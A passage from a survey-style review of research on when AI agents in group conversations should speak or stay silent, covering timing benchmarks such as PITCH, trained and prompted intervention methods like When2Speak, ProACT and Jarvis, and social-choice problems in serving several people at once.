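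More than 82% of the time, participants preferred Inner Thoughts to a system that predicted the next speaker and gave the agent a fixed persona. The preference was clear, but the baseline was weak, because such predictions had done badly on open turns. The conversations were also social, so the study didn't test whether the agent would help or hinder people working on a task.

A later test was less favourable. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out from discussion who among them is secretly a werewolf. The agents could send only four messages per game day. They needed a rating of 4.0 to speak on an open turn and 4.3 to interrupt. The comparison agents spoke on open turns with a fixed probability of 0.3.

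Ten people watched replays of 60 games between AI agents. They rated the timing of the adapted agents at 3.9 out of 7 on average and that of the comparison agents at 3.3, but neither this difference nor any of the other five was statistically significant. Four people found the comparison agents more natural overall, three chose the adapted ones, and three had no preference. The most common complaint about the adapted agents was that they didn't answer direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues blame the delay from five model calls per decision, compared with two for the comparison agents. Such a delay can make an agent miss the right moment to speak. The researchers also note that their method changes what agents say as well as when they say it, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of timing.

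### Learning from labelled turns

A developer can also train a model on conversations in which every turn is labeled with whether the agent should speak. A language model must always produce some output, so these datasets use a special symbol for silence, and the model learns to write it when it has nothing to add.

Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) simulated discussions in two stages for *DiscussLLM*. Each discussion contains an explicit trigger for one of five kinds of intervention: correcting a fact, defining a concept, supplying data, identifying a source, or synthesizing the discussion.

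In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) expanded this approach. They started with 16,000 questions and answers from Yahoo Answers. For each, one model invented a social setting and chose a kind of intervention, and another wrote a conversation among two to six people and an AI agent. This produced 216,799 examples, each with up to eight recent messages and the decision to speak or stay silent. Silence is correct in about 87% of the test examples. Nobody addresses the agent before 86% of its interventions, so it usually has to decide to speak without being asked.

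Nama and colleagues measured how often a model spoke when it should have been silent, and how often it was silent when it should have spoken. Their rates for Llama 3.1 8B translate into roughly these numbers per 100 turns, of which 13 call for an intervention:

| Version of the model | Unwanted messages | Wanted messages sent | Wanted messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 64 | 11 | 2 |
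| Trained on the labels | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Further trained with rewards | 20 | 11 | 2 |

Before training on the labels, the model talked most of the time, but afterward it missed about half of its opportunities to speak. A model with 70 billion parameters did barely better than one with 8 billion. The two smallest models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, learned to always stay silent, which is correct on 87% of turns.

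The reward training recovered most of the missed opportunities, but compared with training on labels alone, it added about 4 wanted messages and 16 unwanted ones per 100 turns. It is therefore an improvement only if the benefit of a wanted message is nearly four times the harm of an unwanted one. In the worked example, the benefit is 7 (ignoring self-repair) and the harm is 3, so the more cautious model, trained on labels alone, is better.

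Nama and colleagues attribute the change to rewards that reflect the unequal harm of interrupting and missing an opportunity to speak, but their own tests suggest it came mainly from balancing the examples used in reward training. Half of these examples called for speech, instead of one in eight. With this balance and a plain reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the model missed 20% of its opportunities, down from 52%. In the same test, which used a single training run, the model missed 25% with the full reward and interrupted slightly less often. Quadrupling the extra penalty for interrupting had no consistent effect.

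A model trained on balanced examples acts as if problems were four times as common as they are in the test. Adjusting the probability at which the model speaks might achieve much the same result as reward training. Nama and colleagues propose this adjustment as a next step, since their reward-trained models falsely interrupt on more than 10% of silent turns, the limit the team set.

The results above come from models that only had to choose between speaking and staying silent. When the 8-billion-parameter model also had to write its message, it missed 77% of its opportunities to speak instead of 52%. This may be because silence is a single symbol, while the probability of speaking is split among many ways to begin a message. Silence can then be the most likely output even when speaking is more likely overall. The higher miss rate supports Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy's proposal to separate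 the decision to act from the wording.

*Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani and colleagues, 2026) uses existing conversations instead of invented ones. According to Nama and colleagues, it takes about 120,000 decision points from recorded meetings, company earnings calls and the sitcom *Friends*, and relabels each as a language model's choice between speaking and staying silent. These conversations are more natural, but none included an AI assistant, and people's reasons for speaking or staying silent in them may not apply to one. For example, a junior employee may stay silent in a meeting because of rank, and scriptwriters time interruptions for laughs.

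### Diagnosing a breakdown first

In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask a model to identify what has gone wrong before it decides whether to speak. Their framework covers eight kinds of breakdown: conflict, uncertainty, underspecified plans, forgotten constraints, goal drift, discussion loops, unequal participation, and risky commitments. Several of these can occur while everyone agrees. For example, a team that agrees on a plan over its budget has forgotten a constraint, even though it has no frictive state.

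If ProACT's model finds a breakdown that warrants intervention, it selects a matching "skill", a short set of instructions for handling the problem. It then writes a brief message to the group, such as a reminder about a forgotten budget or a suggestion for reaching a decision when an argument is going in circles. Like Inner Thoughts, ProACT uses only prompts.

To test it, Yang and colleagues assembled 3,244 decision points, 2,444 from GitHub discussions and recorded meetings and 800 from synthetic conversations. Several language models proposed the labels. Two doctoral students reviewed 740 unclear cases and kept 694. Their instructions were to choose intervention only if speaking at that moment would probably help, and silence if the group was already resolving the problem. Half of the final examples call for intervention.

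Yang and colleagues ran five models with and without ProACT, and had a smaller model, GPT-5.4-Nano, judge the results. ProACT improved every measure for every model. For example, the share of Kimi K2.5's decisions that the judge rated appropriate rose from 22% to 87%. But the comparison system just generated the next reply, and with GPT-5.4 it replied at every point labelled for silence. Some of ProACT's advantage must therefore come from allowing the model to stay silent, and a single sentence in the prompt might provide much of that benefit.

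The results for GPT-5.4 also show how uncertain the labels are. The judge accepted 65% of the comparison system's replies at points labelled for silence. ProACT stayed silent at about 28% of the points labelled for intervention, and the judge accepted 84% of those silences. Yang and colleagues argue that many of these silences were reasonable because people were already dealing with the issue. That may be right, but the judge's verdicts are weak evidence about timing, because it often accepts the opposite of what the label calls for.

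GPT-5.4 with ProACT still spoke at 39% of the points labeled for silence. In a chat where 13% of turns call for intervention, as in When2Speak, that would mean about 34 unwanted messages and 9 wanted ones per 100 turns. A benchmark with equal numbers of turns for speaking and for silence understates this problem in real use.

One finding suggests that the diagnosis itself helps. ProACT raised the quality of GPT-5.4's interventions by 0.2 points on a five-point scale within the first ten turns, and by 1.4 points after turn 500. By then the group has had time to forget things, and a model that sees only the last eight messages, like those trained on When2Speak, couldn't remind anyone of them.

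### Learning from what happens afterwards

The labels in these datasets are opinions about what an agent should do. An agent could instead learn from the results of its decisions, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Nama and colleagues' reward training doesn't do this. Each example ends with a single decision, so the training doesn't include what the group would have done next, and the reward mainly depends on whether the decision matches the label.

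Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on records of people making decisions with AI assistance. Learning offline from such records avoids exposing people to a badly trained agent while it experiments. The policies choose which kind of assistance to give, to whom and when. The two objectives were the accuracy of the decisions and how much the person learned about the task. These can conflict, since telling Ana the answer would improve her score immediately but might teach her less than asking her a question.

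An agent that learns from outcomes could account for the value of waiting without separately estimating how likely a group is to fix its own mistakes. If the agent has stayed silent in many similar situations and the groups recovered 60% of the time, the average result of silence already reflects that. But the records must include times when the agent stayed silent. If it always spoke up, there is no evidence of what would have happened otherwise, and offline learning can't collect any. Also, Buçinca and colleagues studied assistance to individuals, who had no teammates to catch their mistakes.

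Moghaddam and Alipour count this study among the nine works in their review that learn an intervention policy. Six others use rules or thresholds, and the remaining 35 are designed to use a single intervention. They note that rules are easy to inspect but work poorly when conditions change. Learned policies can adapt to the person, but almost none of the reviewed works address what such a policy should be allowed to do, and to whom. One design in the review combines the two: a language model suggests actions within a reinforcement-learning controller that people can audit. According to the review, only the works that use reinforcement learning treat the choice among different kinds of help as one decision. The others mostly study one kind of help, or its timing, in isolation.

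### Who decides that the agent should have spoken?

These methods differ most in what they treat as the right moment:

| Method | Source of the right decision | Balance between false alarms and misses | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LookOut | What the user did next | Utilities or thresholds that users can set | Delays until the user is likely to be ready |
| Inner Thoughts | The model's rating of its own thoughts | Thresholds set by the developer | Stores unspoken thoughts |
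| When2Speak | The model that wrote the conversation | Mix of training examples, plus rewards | No separate option |
| ProACT | Language models, with human review of unclear cases | Written instructions | Stays silent if the group is already fixing the problem |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Measured results | Follows from the chosen objective | Possible if the records include silences |

If a user opened the calendar soon after reading an email, LookOut could record that email as one where help would have been useful. Group agents lack this kind of signal, because no single action shows that a group would have welcomed a question about the 4. Researchers could ask the participants, but none of the training labels above come from participants.

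The label "silent" also covers several situations: there may be no problem, the group may be fixing one, or the agent may have something useful to say that can wait. ProACT's instructions cover the second situation, but only once a repair is under way. In the worked example, nobody has started a repair yet, but the agent should wait because one is likely. A model trained simply to choose between speaking and silence can learn to wait in such cases only if the labels already reflect that judgement.

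When2Speak even gives the agent a small bonus for speaking up to two turns before the labelled moment. Nama and colleagues reason that a slightly early contribution is more useful than none. This makes sense if the agent would otherwise miss its chance to contribute, but less sense if the group would have used those two turns to correct itself.

### Why planted interventions may teach the wrong timing

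The decision to intervene is usually made before a synthetic conversation is written. The prompt for When2Speak specifies the kind of intervention, supplies a reference answer, and calls for a conversation in which the agent speaks one to three times after a clear trigger. The invented participants then run into the kind of gap that the agent is there to fill. Some may correct each other, but the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

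Yang and colleagues exclude self-repair from their synthetic examples. Their prompt forbids the group to resolve the issue before the final message, and they discard conversations in which people are already fixing it. The conversation then stops, and the agent has to act. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can recognise a forgotten deadline, but an agent that learned timing from these examples would learn only from problems that persist until it speaks. In the worked example, the threshold is 0.3 with no self-repair and 0.75 with a repair rate of 0.6, so an agent could handle every planted problem correctly and still interrupt real groups far too often.

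Planted interventions also distort how often help seems necessary. In When2Speak, 97% of the conversations contain at least one intervention, so a model may learn that almost every discussion needs one. A developer could correct for this by raising the threshold for speaking, but that wouldn't teach the model which problems a group is likely to solve alone.

A model may also learn to recognise how the generator writes triggers. If the invented speakers tend to wonder aloud about a fact just before the agent supplies it, that pattern predicts the label better than the state of the discussion does. The test conversations in When2Speak come from the same generator, so a model that relied on such patterns would still score well. Neither Nama and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested their agents in live groups, so the size of these effects is unknown.

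Real transcripts could supply some of what is missing. Yang and colleagues' annotators saw each GitHub discussion only up to the decision point, but the discussion often continued. A researcher could use the later messages to check whether people fixed the problem and how long they took, then estimate the repair rate for each kind of breakdown from many such cases. Those transcripts show only what happens when no agent speaks. To measure the effect of speaking, researchers would need an agent that finds similar problems in many groups and decides at random whether to raise each one immediately or hold back.

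## How well do agents time their interventions in conversations between people?

A chat transcript doesn't show when people would have welcomed a message that nobody sent, so Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked people about chats they had just taken part in. The resulting benchmark, PITCH (Proactive Intervention Timing in Chat), covers 35 unscripted chats with 89 participants. It contains 384 messages that an AI agent could have added and 1,091 judgements about when each should have appeared.

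### How PITCH collects its judgements

In the first phase, groups of two to four people chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes. They discussed a research question in 21 of the chats and planned a trip or an event in the other 14. At least half of the planning groups were pairs.

In the second phase, participants reread their conversation and wrote factual messages that could have helped, using search and AI drafting if they wanted. One message, for a trip to Boston, suggests cheaper seafood restaurants.

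In the third phase, the members independently judged one another's messages, as they had already done for their own. For each message, they marked an ideal turn, after which it should appear, and an acceptable window, from when it becomes relevant to the last point where it is still useful. They could also say that the message shouldn't appear at all.

In the fourth phase, the members saw each other's choices and could revise their own, but did not have to agree. They kept their original ideal turn in 85% of the judgements they revisited.

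PITCH then fixes the messages, and the models being tested choose only where to put them. If each model wrote its own message, a bad result could come from poor timing or poor content, and a weak model might never find the useful information. Before the test, a language model removed phrases such as "As you mentioned earlier", which would have revealed the right place. PITCH therefore isolates timing, which FAAF's training and tests left out.

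The study provides much less evidence about whether an agent should speak at all. Participants wrote only messages they thought would help, and just 44 of the 1,091 judgements (4%) were that a message shouldn't appear.

### How far people agree about timing

The members who judged a message all chose the same ideal turn only 30% of the time. The median gap between the earliest and latest choices was two turns, but for one message in ten it was about 19 turns or more. Members agreed much more about which turns were acceptable. The median window of turns that a member found acceptable was six or seven turns long (the paper gives both figures), and 77% of the messages had at least one turn that everyone accepted.

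People tended to agree on where a message belonged when it had an obvious place, such as after someone asked what a bus fare cost. They disagreed more when it could serve two purposes. One suggestion about snacks fitted both the moment when food first came up and a much later return to the topic. Averaging those two positions could put the message in a discussion of something else, so Wang and colleagues keep every member's choice as a possible right answer.

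To see how the scoring works, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are planning a trip and judge a message about hotel prices:

| | Ideal turn | Acceptable window |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 17–24 |
| Ben | 22 | 19–26 |
| Chloe | 30 | 21–33 |

If a model inserts the message after turn 18, it misses all three ideal turns. The placement is inside Ana's window, so it counts as a hit for "anyone's window", but it is outside the unanimous window, which runs from turn 21 to turn 24. Its endorsement share, the fraction of members who accept the placement, is one third. Its timing drift is −2, because the nearest ideal turn is two turns later. A message after turn 12 would be premature for every member.

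### Live decisions and hindsight

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them in both a standard and a maximum-reasoning setting, for a total of 28 configurations. In the live test, or "replay", a model reads the chat one turn at a time and decides whether to insert the message now. Once it inserts the message, it can't change its decision. In the second test, the model can see five turns past the point where it inserts the message. In the third, it reads the whole chat before picking a turn.

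| Who chose, and what they could see | Anyone's ideal turn | Anyone's window | Unanimous window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, with five later turns | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, with the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Outside annotators, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages that had a unanimous window.

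When given the whole chat, the models placed messages about as well as the group members did. On average, 76.8% of a group accepted a model's placement, while 76.1% of the other members accepted a participant's own placement after deliberation. In the live test, acceptance of the models' placements fell to 34.5%. The models can evidently identify where a message belongs when given the finished conversation.

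When agents intervened live, they spoke too early far more often than too late. In 46.4% of cases they spoke before any participant's window had opened, and in only 1.0% after every window had closed. On average they spoke 27% of the way through the conversation, whereas participants placed messages about halfway through. Premature messages came an average of 15 turns before the nearest ideal turn, which helps explain why five extra turns made so little difference.

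The format of the test contributes to this. A yes is final, so the model has to say no on every turn before the window opens. If it wrongly says yes on just 3% of turns, and the first window opens after 20 turns, it will speak too early in 46% of conversations. Small error rates per turn would add up in the same way for an agent watching a real chat.

But the test may exaggerate the problem because, unlike in real use, the model has the finished message from the first turn. The prompt also describes that message as information that "could help the group's conversation". An agent that writes its own messages might not think of cheap seafood until somebody complains about restaurant prices, and would then have fewer chances to bring it up too soon.

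### Are people better at this than models?

Wang and colleagues recruited annotators online who hadn't taken part in the chats. These annotators read the chats turn by turn, as the models did, and could earn a bonus for placing messages inside a window. They matched someone's ideal turn 23.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the models, and were too early in 39.7% of cases, compared with 46.4% for the models.

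This is weak evidence that people are better. The number of annotator placements is 192 in the main text but 331 in an appendix, with the same percentages. Even with 331 placements, the margin of error on the ideal-turn score is nearly five points, about as large as the difference in scores. The researchers also excluded annotators who seemed to have clicked on the first available turns without reading. This is reasonable, but it removes some premature placements from the human results only.

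The models' figure averages systems with very different results. Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning matched an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the outside annotators, while gpt-oss-120b with reasoning did so 6.2% of the time. The human results do show that the live task is hard for anyone who wasn't part of the conversation.

None of these models were trained specifically in when to speak, so agents with that training may not tend to speak early. The Llama model that Nama and colleagues trained to write its own messages interrupted on only 0.7% of the turns when it should have stayed silent, though it also missed most of its opportunities to speak.

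### Relevance and waiting in the reasoning traces

Wang and colleagues could inspect the reasoning of thirteen of the models. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the tested models, to classify the justifications in 4,349 live runs. In 92.8% of the runs, the justification was only that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. In 7.0%, it gave a reason why this was the right moment. In 0.14%, or about six runs, it explicitly weighed waiting.

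Wang and colleagues conclude that models treat relevance as a sufficient reason to speak. The traces support this, but they come only from the moment when a model decided to speak. If a model considered waiting on turn 12 and then waited, its reasoning on that turn wouldn't be counted. The 0.14% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models consider waiting.

Participants' windows open when the message becomes relevant, so if a message arrives before every window, all the members who placed it thought, at least in hindsight, that it was not yet relevant. Many premature placements may therefore be mistakes about relevance as well as failures to wait. For example, when someone mentions Boston, a list of seafood restaurants is broadly on topic, but the group may still be deciding how to get there. Telling a model to consider waiting might not help if it already treats the list as needed.

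The prompt may also matter. It is a question about whether to insert the message now, and it leaves out the downside of speaking too soon and the fact that a yes is final. Wang and colleagues suggest trying other prompts next.

### Jarvis: waiting by rule

In *Jarvis*, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) don't let the language model decide whether to speak. Jarvis is a speech agent that joins Zoom meetings as an extra participant. The group gives it a document beforehand, and it speaks when people misstate or can't recall something in the document and don't resolve it themselves. It also answers questions that begin with "Hey agent".

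The system first splits the document into numbered sentences. After each turn in the conversation, except for remarks like "yeah" and "uh-huh", it runs two processes at the same time.

The monitor, a language model, assigns the turn to one of six categories. Three are problems: a wrong fact, a missing fact that the document contains, and a claim wrongly attributed to the document. The other three require no intervention: an accurate discussion, a change of subject, and a question that the document can't answer. If there is a problem, the monitor names the point at issue and cites the relevant sentences by number.

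In the self-repair check, the same model judges whether the participants have already fixed any earlier problem. An ordinary program then checks the model's answer. It marks a factual error as fixed only if the correct value appears in the last three turns, with any numbers matching exactly. Repeating the question or saying "I can't recall" doesn't count as a fix.

A ledger lists open problems and counts how often the monitor has detected each one. A fixed rule, called the gate, lets Jarvis speak when a problem's count reaches two, as long as the problem is still open and Jarvis hasn't just dealt with it. Another model call then writes the correction. If the correction can't cite a sentence in the document, Jarvis says nothing.

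In one published example, a speaker says that the Amazon Kindle app received 207 accessibility reviews, when the paper under discussion says 203. Jarvis has detected this error only once, so it stays silent. The other speaker wonders aloud what the number means, and the first says, "Wait, actually I think I misremembered that", and gives the right figure, which resolves the problem. If the group had gone on to use 207 in its reasoning, a second detection would have allowed Jarvis to step in.

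The gate makes the agent wait because the group may notice a problem on its own, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is. The agent therefore waits equally long for every problem.

### The test with planted problems

To test this part of the system, Oh and colleagues built a dataset, CHI-180-proactive, from 180 papers on human-computer interaction. For each paper, language models wrote conversations between two researchers, with 24 planted events. In some events the speakers leave an error or question unresolved, and in matching ones they find the right answer themselves. The synthetic conversations in When2Speak and ProACT, by contrast, give agents little or no practice with such self-repair.

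Jarvis intervened in 91% of the 1,800 information gaps and 77% of the 720 uncorrected errors. When it intervened, its response was at least partly correct 97% of the time for information gaps and 95% of the time for errors. It stayed silent 97% of the time after the speakers had corrected their own error, and equally often after they had answered their own question.

When Oh and colleagues removed both the gate and the self-repair check, Jarvis stayed silent in only 16% of the self-corrected cases and spoke before the repair in 80%. Waiting matters here, but it also makes Jarvis miss some errors. In 44 of the 166 errors it missed, the gate required a second detection that never came. In 117 of the 166, including some of those 44, the error was a fact from a different paper, which Jarvis could recognise only by noticing that its own document did not contain it.

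The conversations may make waiting easier than it is in practice. When nobody will correct an error, the second speaker adopts it over the next two turns, which gives the monitor another chance to detect it. When a correction is coming, the second speaker gives only a short reply, and the correction always arrives two turns after the error. An agent could tell many of these cases apart by checking whether anyone repeats the error, without understanding the correction. Testing the gate without the self-repair check would show how much each contributes, but Oh and colleagues only removed them together.

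Real people are less orderly than the speakers in Jarvis's dataset. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), a language model scored human conversations at only 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. Unclear intentions, incomplete answers and digressions were all fairly common. Someone who mumbles half a correction and then changes the subject would be a harder test for Jarvis.

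### Jarvis in live meetings

Oh and colleagues then tried Jarvis with 23 people in 14 Zoom sessions about a research paper. A member of the research team led every session and deliberately made errors from a prepared list. The groups were very small, with two participants and the leader in nine sessions and one participant and the leader in the other five.

Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times and actually spoke 134 times. It made 85% of the decisions within two turns of the problem. Of the 164 interventions, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right, and one was wrong (it never played). The researchers also counted everything it could have reacted to:

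| Problem | Total | Jarvis acted first | A person corrected it first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
| Spontaneous error | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Question or information gap | 107 | 84 | 5 | 18 |

The spontaneous errors are the most useful evidence because nobody chose them to suit the system. Jarvis acted on 59% of the 32 spontaneous errors, close to the 62% for planted errors, but 32 cases are too few for a precise comparison.

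People corrected only 14 of the 116 errors before Jarvis acted. Jarvis usually acted within two turns, so the study can't show how many more the group would have caught on the third or fourth. The leader also knew which errors were deliberate and had a reason to leave them alone. In the last two parts of each session, the researchers changed the number of detections needed to open the gate. Jarvis intervened 40 times when one detection was enough and 20 times when it needed three. Participants' ratings didn't clearly favour either setting.

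### Speaking up or raising a hand

Unlike a chat message, which can sit unread, a spoken message takes up everyone's time. Jarvis can start speaking in two ways. In the first, it waits for about two seconds of silence and then speaks. If someone talks over it for half a second, it stops. It then repeats the whole message if it had barely started, resumes from the interrupted sentence if it had spoken for two to five seconds, and drops the rest if it had spoken for longer. In a separate test, it stopped in 51 of 54 interruptions, with a median delay of about half a second.

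In the second, Jarvis raises its hand in Zoom and waits for someone to say "Go ahead, agent". If nobody does within 60 seconds, it discards the message.

Ten of the 23 participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred that Jarvis speak directly, and eight said it depends. On a five-point scale where higher means less intrusive, the average rating rose from 3.57 with direct speech to 4.70 with the raised hand. However, everyone experienced direct speech first, so some of the increase could come from participants getting used to the agent. Ratings of whether the agent spoke at an appropriate moment were about the same with both methods.

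*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) tested an AI co-host meant to make meetings more inclusive and found a clearer preference for asking. All but one of the people who had participated less than others preferred a co-host that asks questions to one that intervenes on its own. The questions also let the co-host check whether it has understood the situation, whereas Jarvis only asks to speak.

Jarvis waited a median of 6.5 seconds for permission to speak, but one wait in ten lasted more than 50 seconds. In ten cases across the sessions, a person had already supplied the correct fact by the time Jarvis gave it. Oh and colleagues count this as a drawback of the raised hand, since only one of the ten cases happened in the part where Jarvis spoke directly. These cases are also a form of self-repair, though not always independent, because participants could sometimes read the pending answer on the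 screen and say it first.

Participants agreed more about whether Jarvis should show its evidence. In the later parts of each session, it turned a shared viewer to the page it was citing, and 21 of the 23 participants preferred this. The average rating for trust in its answers was 4.74, compared with 2.48 in the part before, though the parts again came in a fixed order.

### Two standards of good timing

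Good timing means different things in Jarvis and PITCH, so these results don't show that Jarvis has solved the problem that PITCH's models fail at. Jarvis should act soon after an error or a question, unless someone resolves it first. The document determines what counts as an error, and the agent has nothing to correct until somebody makes one. In PITCH, the agent should offer information when the members would want it. A list of restaurants doesn't correct anything, so no event in the chat determines when to send it.

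Jarvis's rule might not carry over to open conversation either. Requiring a second detection protects against isolated mistakes by the monitor. But if a model keeps classifying the restaurants as relevant from turn 10 onwards, the second detection will come on turn 11, long before the group wants them. The self-repair check also has no simple equivalent, since a program can look for the number 203 but not for the moment when a group is ready to talk about dinner.

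Jarvis's standard also has a weakness, because a prompt correction isn't always welcome. The 85% figure is based on how long Jarvis took to decide to speak, and nobody asked participants when they would have wanted each correction. In one session, the leader gave Jarvis permission to speak after the group had moved on to a survey, and Jarvis answered an earlier question about audio streaming. PITCH's participants could have placed that message where they wanted it.

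### What a fixed transcript can't show

In PITCH, as in the FAAF tests, the agent's messages never change the conversation. If a model posts hotel prices on turn 12 and the members wanted them on turn 20, the message counts as too early. In a live chat, the same message might have started the discussion of hotels, making it well timed, or it might have disrupted a decision about dates.

Participants also chose their ideal turns knowing how the conversation ended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can't establish whether an intervention would have helped, and people might want something different during the conversation. Participants judged each message separately. The benchmark has about 11 messages per chat, with a median length of 67 words, compared with 10 for the people's own turns. A participant could welcome any one of these messages and still be annoyed by an agent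 that posted them all.

Live experiments can measure the effect on the group. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member had some information that the others lacked. After new messages arrived, GPT-5 gave a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's advocate message each a score from 0 to 100 for likely helpfulness. It sent the highest-scoring one only if the score was above 70. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded its message and started again with the updated chat.

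All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the agent and 56.5% of groups with it. The agent didn't know which candidate was best. The percentage was the same whether the agent wrote to the whole group or to members privately.

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Its agent searches the web for facts and weighs how urgent a contribution is against how recently it last spoke. Groups of four or five baseball fans picked the winning team 76.4% of the time with the agent and 60.0% without it, but the agent made no detectable difference when they predicted the total number of runs. Most of the researchers work for Unanimous AI, which has a commercial interest in such agents.

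Both experiments compared groups that had an agent with groups that had none, so they show the combined effect of what the agent said and when it said it. Groups that received the same summaries and baseball statistics at random moments might have done just as well.

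## Whose preferences should the agent follow when teammates disagree?

The card and block puzzles have right answers, so an agent that helps a group find them does what every member wants. Other disagreements have no right answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe now have to choose a supplier, with the agent in their chat.

Suppose Ana says the cheaper supplier often delivers late, and Ben says it doesn't. They disagree about a fact, so a friction intervention suits this conflict. The agent can ask what each of them is basing their claim on, someone checks the delivery records, and either Ana or Ben changes their mind.

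Now suppose Ana and Ben both accept that the cheaper supplier is late with 8% of its orders. Ben thinks the saving is worth the delays, but Ana, who has to apologise to the customers, doesn't. This is a conflict over goals. They could look at the evidence again to find out how large the saving is, but they could know everything about both suppliers and still want different ones.

Teammates can also disagree about how the agent should behave. Members of the PITCH chats often wanted the same message at different moments. Chloe wants the agent to question every assumption, while Ben wants it to stay quiet unless someone asks. A prompt to re-examine the evidence wouldn't settle their disagreement, and Ben would see it as another interruption.

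Real disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about standards. Whether a supplier is reliable enough, for example, depends on how often it delivers late and how many late deliveries are acceptable. If Ana would accept 5% and Ben 10%, records showing that 8% were late wouldn't settle the argument. An agent that mistakes this for a purely factual dispute may keep asking for evidence, which helps whoever benefits from delay. It would do better to ask Ana and Ben what rate each would accept.

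### Three rules for one intervention

Suppose the agent is considering a reminder about the late-delivery penalties in the team's contracts. Compared with silence, the reminder is worth +6 to Ana and −2 each to Ben and Chloe, who have heard enough about deliveries and want to finish.

| Rule | Verdict | What the agent has to compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Speak (+2 against 0) | The size of their gains and losses |
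| Majority | Stay silent (two against one) | Nothing |
| Protect the worst-off | Stay silent (−2 against 0) | Who ends up worst off |

The total makes sense only if everyone uses the same scale. If a loss that Ben and Chloe rate −2 is as bad as one Ana would rate −4, the total is −2 and the agent should stay silent. Majority rule avoids this problem because it uses only each person's own preference between the two options. But it ignores how much they care, so it would favour silence even if the reminder were worth +600 to Ana.

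The third rule's result depends on how well off each person is at the start. In the table, all three start equally well off. If Ana instead starts at 1 and the others at 10, the reminder moves them to 7, 8 and 8. The worst-off person then has 7 instead of 1, so the rule now favours speaking. An agent that considers only gains and losses can't distinguish this case from the one in the table.

The result also depends on whether the rule applies to one intervention or to the whole policy. If Ana, Ben and Chloe take turns being the one who gains 6, each is 2 points ahead after three interventions, and all three rules favour speaking. If Ana gains every time, she is 18 points ahead and the others have each lost 6, but an agent that judges each message separately would miss this imbalance.

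Sometimes the agent has an option that is best under all the rules. For example, a private reminder to Ana might be worth +5 to her and nothing to the others.

### What social choice theory rules out

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that it should guide which people give feedback to AI systems, what kind of feedback they give, and how developers combine it. The question of who gives feedback is easy to overlook in a chat. The warehouse manager who will have to unload the deliveries isn't a member of the chat, so an agent that combines only the members' preferences ignores hers.

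Majority rule works well with two options. Trouble starts when the agent could also send a private message:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | public message | private message | silence |
| Ben | private message | silence | public message |
| Chloe | silence | public message | private message |

Two of the three teammates prefer a public message to a private one, two prefer a private message to silence, and two prefer silence to a public message, so whichever option the agent chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

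The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet three modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what people think of a third, and no single person always gets their way. The theorem doesn't apply to adding up gains, which uses more information than rankings, but the agent then again needs a common scale for measuring those gains. So a designer has to decide which condition to give up.

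Developers who train models on pooled human judgements are using an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes conditions under which such methods provably violate desirable properties of aggregation.

### Misstating preferences to a shared assistant

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what everyone wants. If it has to ask people and add up their answers, Ben can report −5 instead of −2, which lowers the total from +2 to −1 and keeps the agent silent. Ana can respond by reporting +10. Soon the total depends more on who is willing to exaggerate than on how much each person wants the reminder.

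*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem by extending the assistance game, a model in which a robot works for one person and has to learn that person's goals. The robot and the person share the same reward, so the person has an incentive to teach the robot honestly. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot serves several people and maximizes some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off. Each person cares only about their own reward, so they may gain by misleading the robot.

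The paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. When a robot learns from demonstrations that matter little in themselves, a deterministic method can give each person one best strategy, whatever the others do, only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. Majority rule on "speak or stay silent" has this property because there are only two outcomes, and adding the private message as a third removes it.

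In a small simulation, optimization programs stood in for two people who each showed a robot one route across a grid. The robot learned a single set of goals from both routes. The second person valued two of three features of the terrain. When the first person valued one of the same features, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first valued only the third feature, a solver found a misleading route that served the second person better. A person can therefore benefit from misleading the robot, but the simulation doesn't show how often real people would try.

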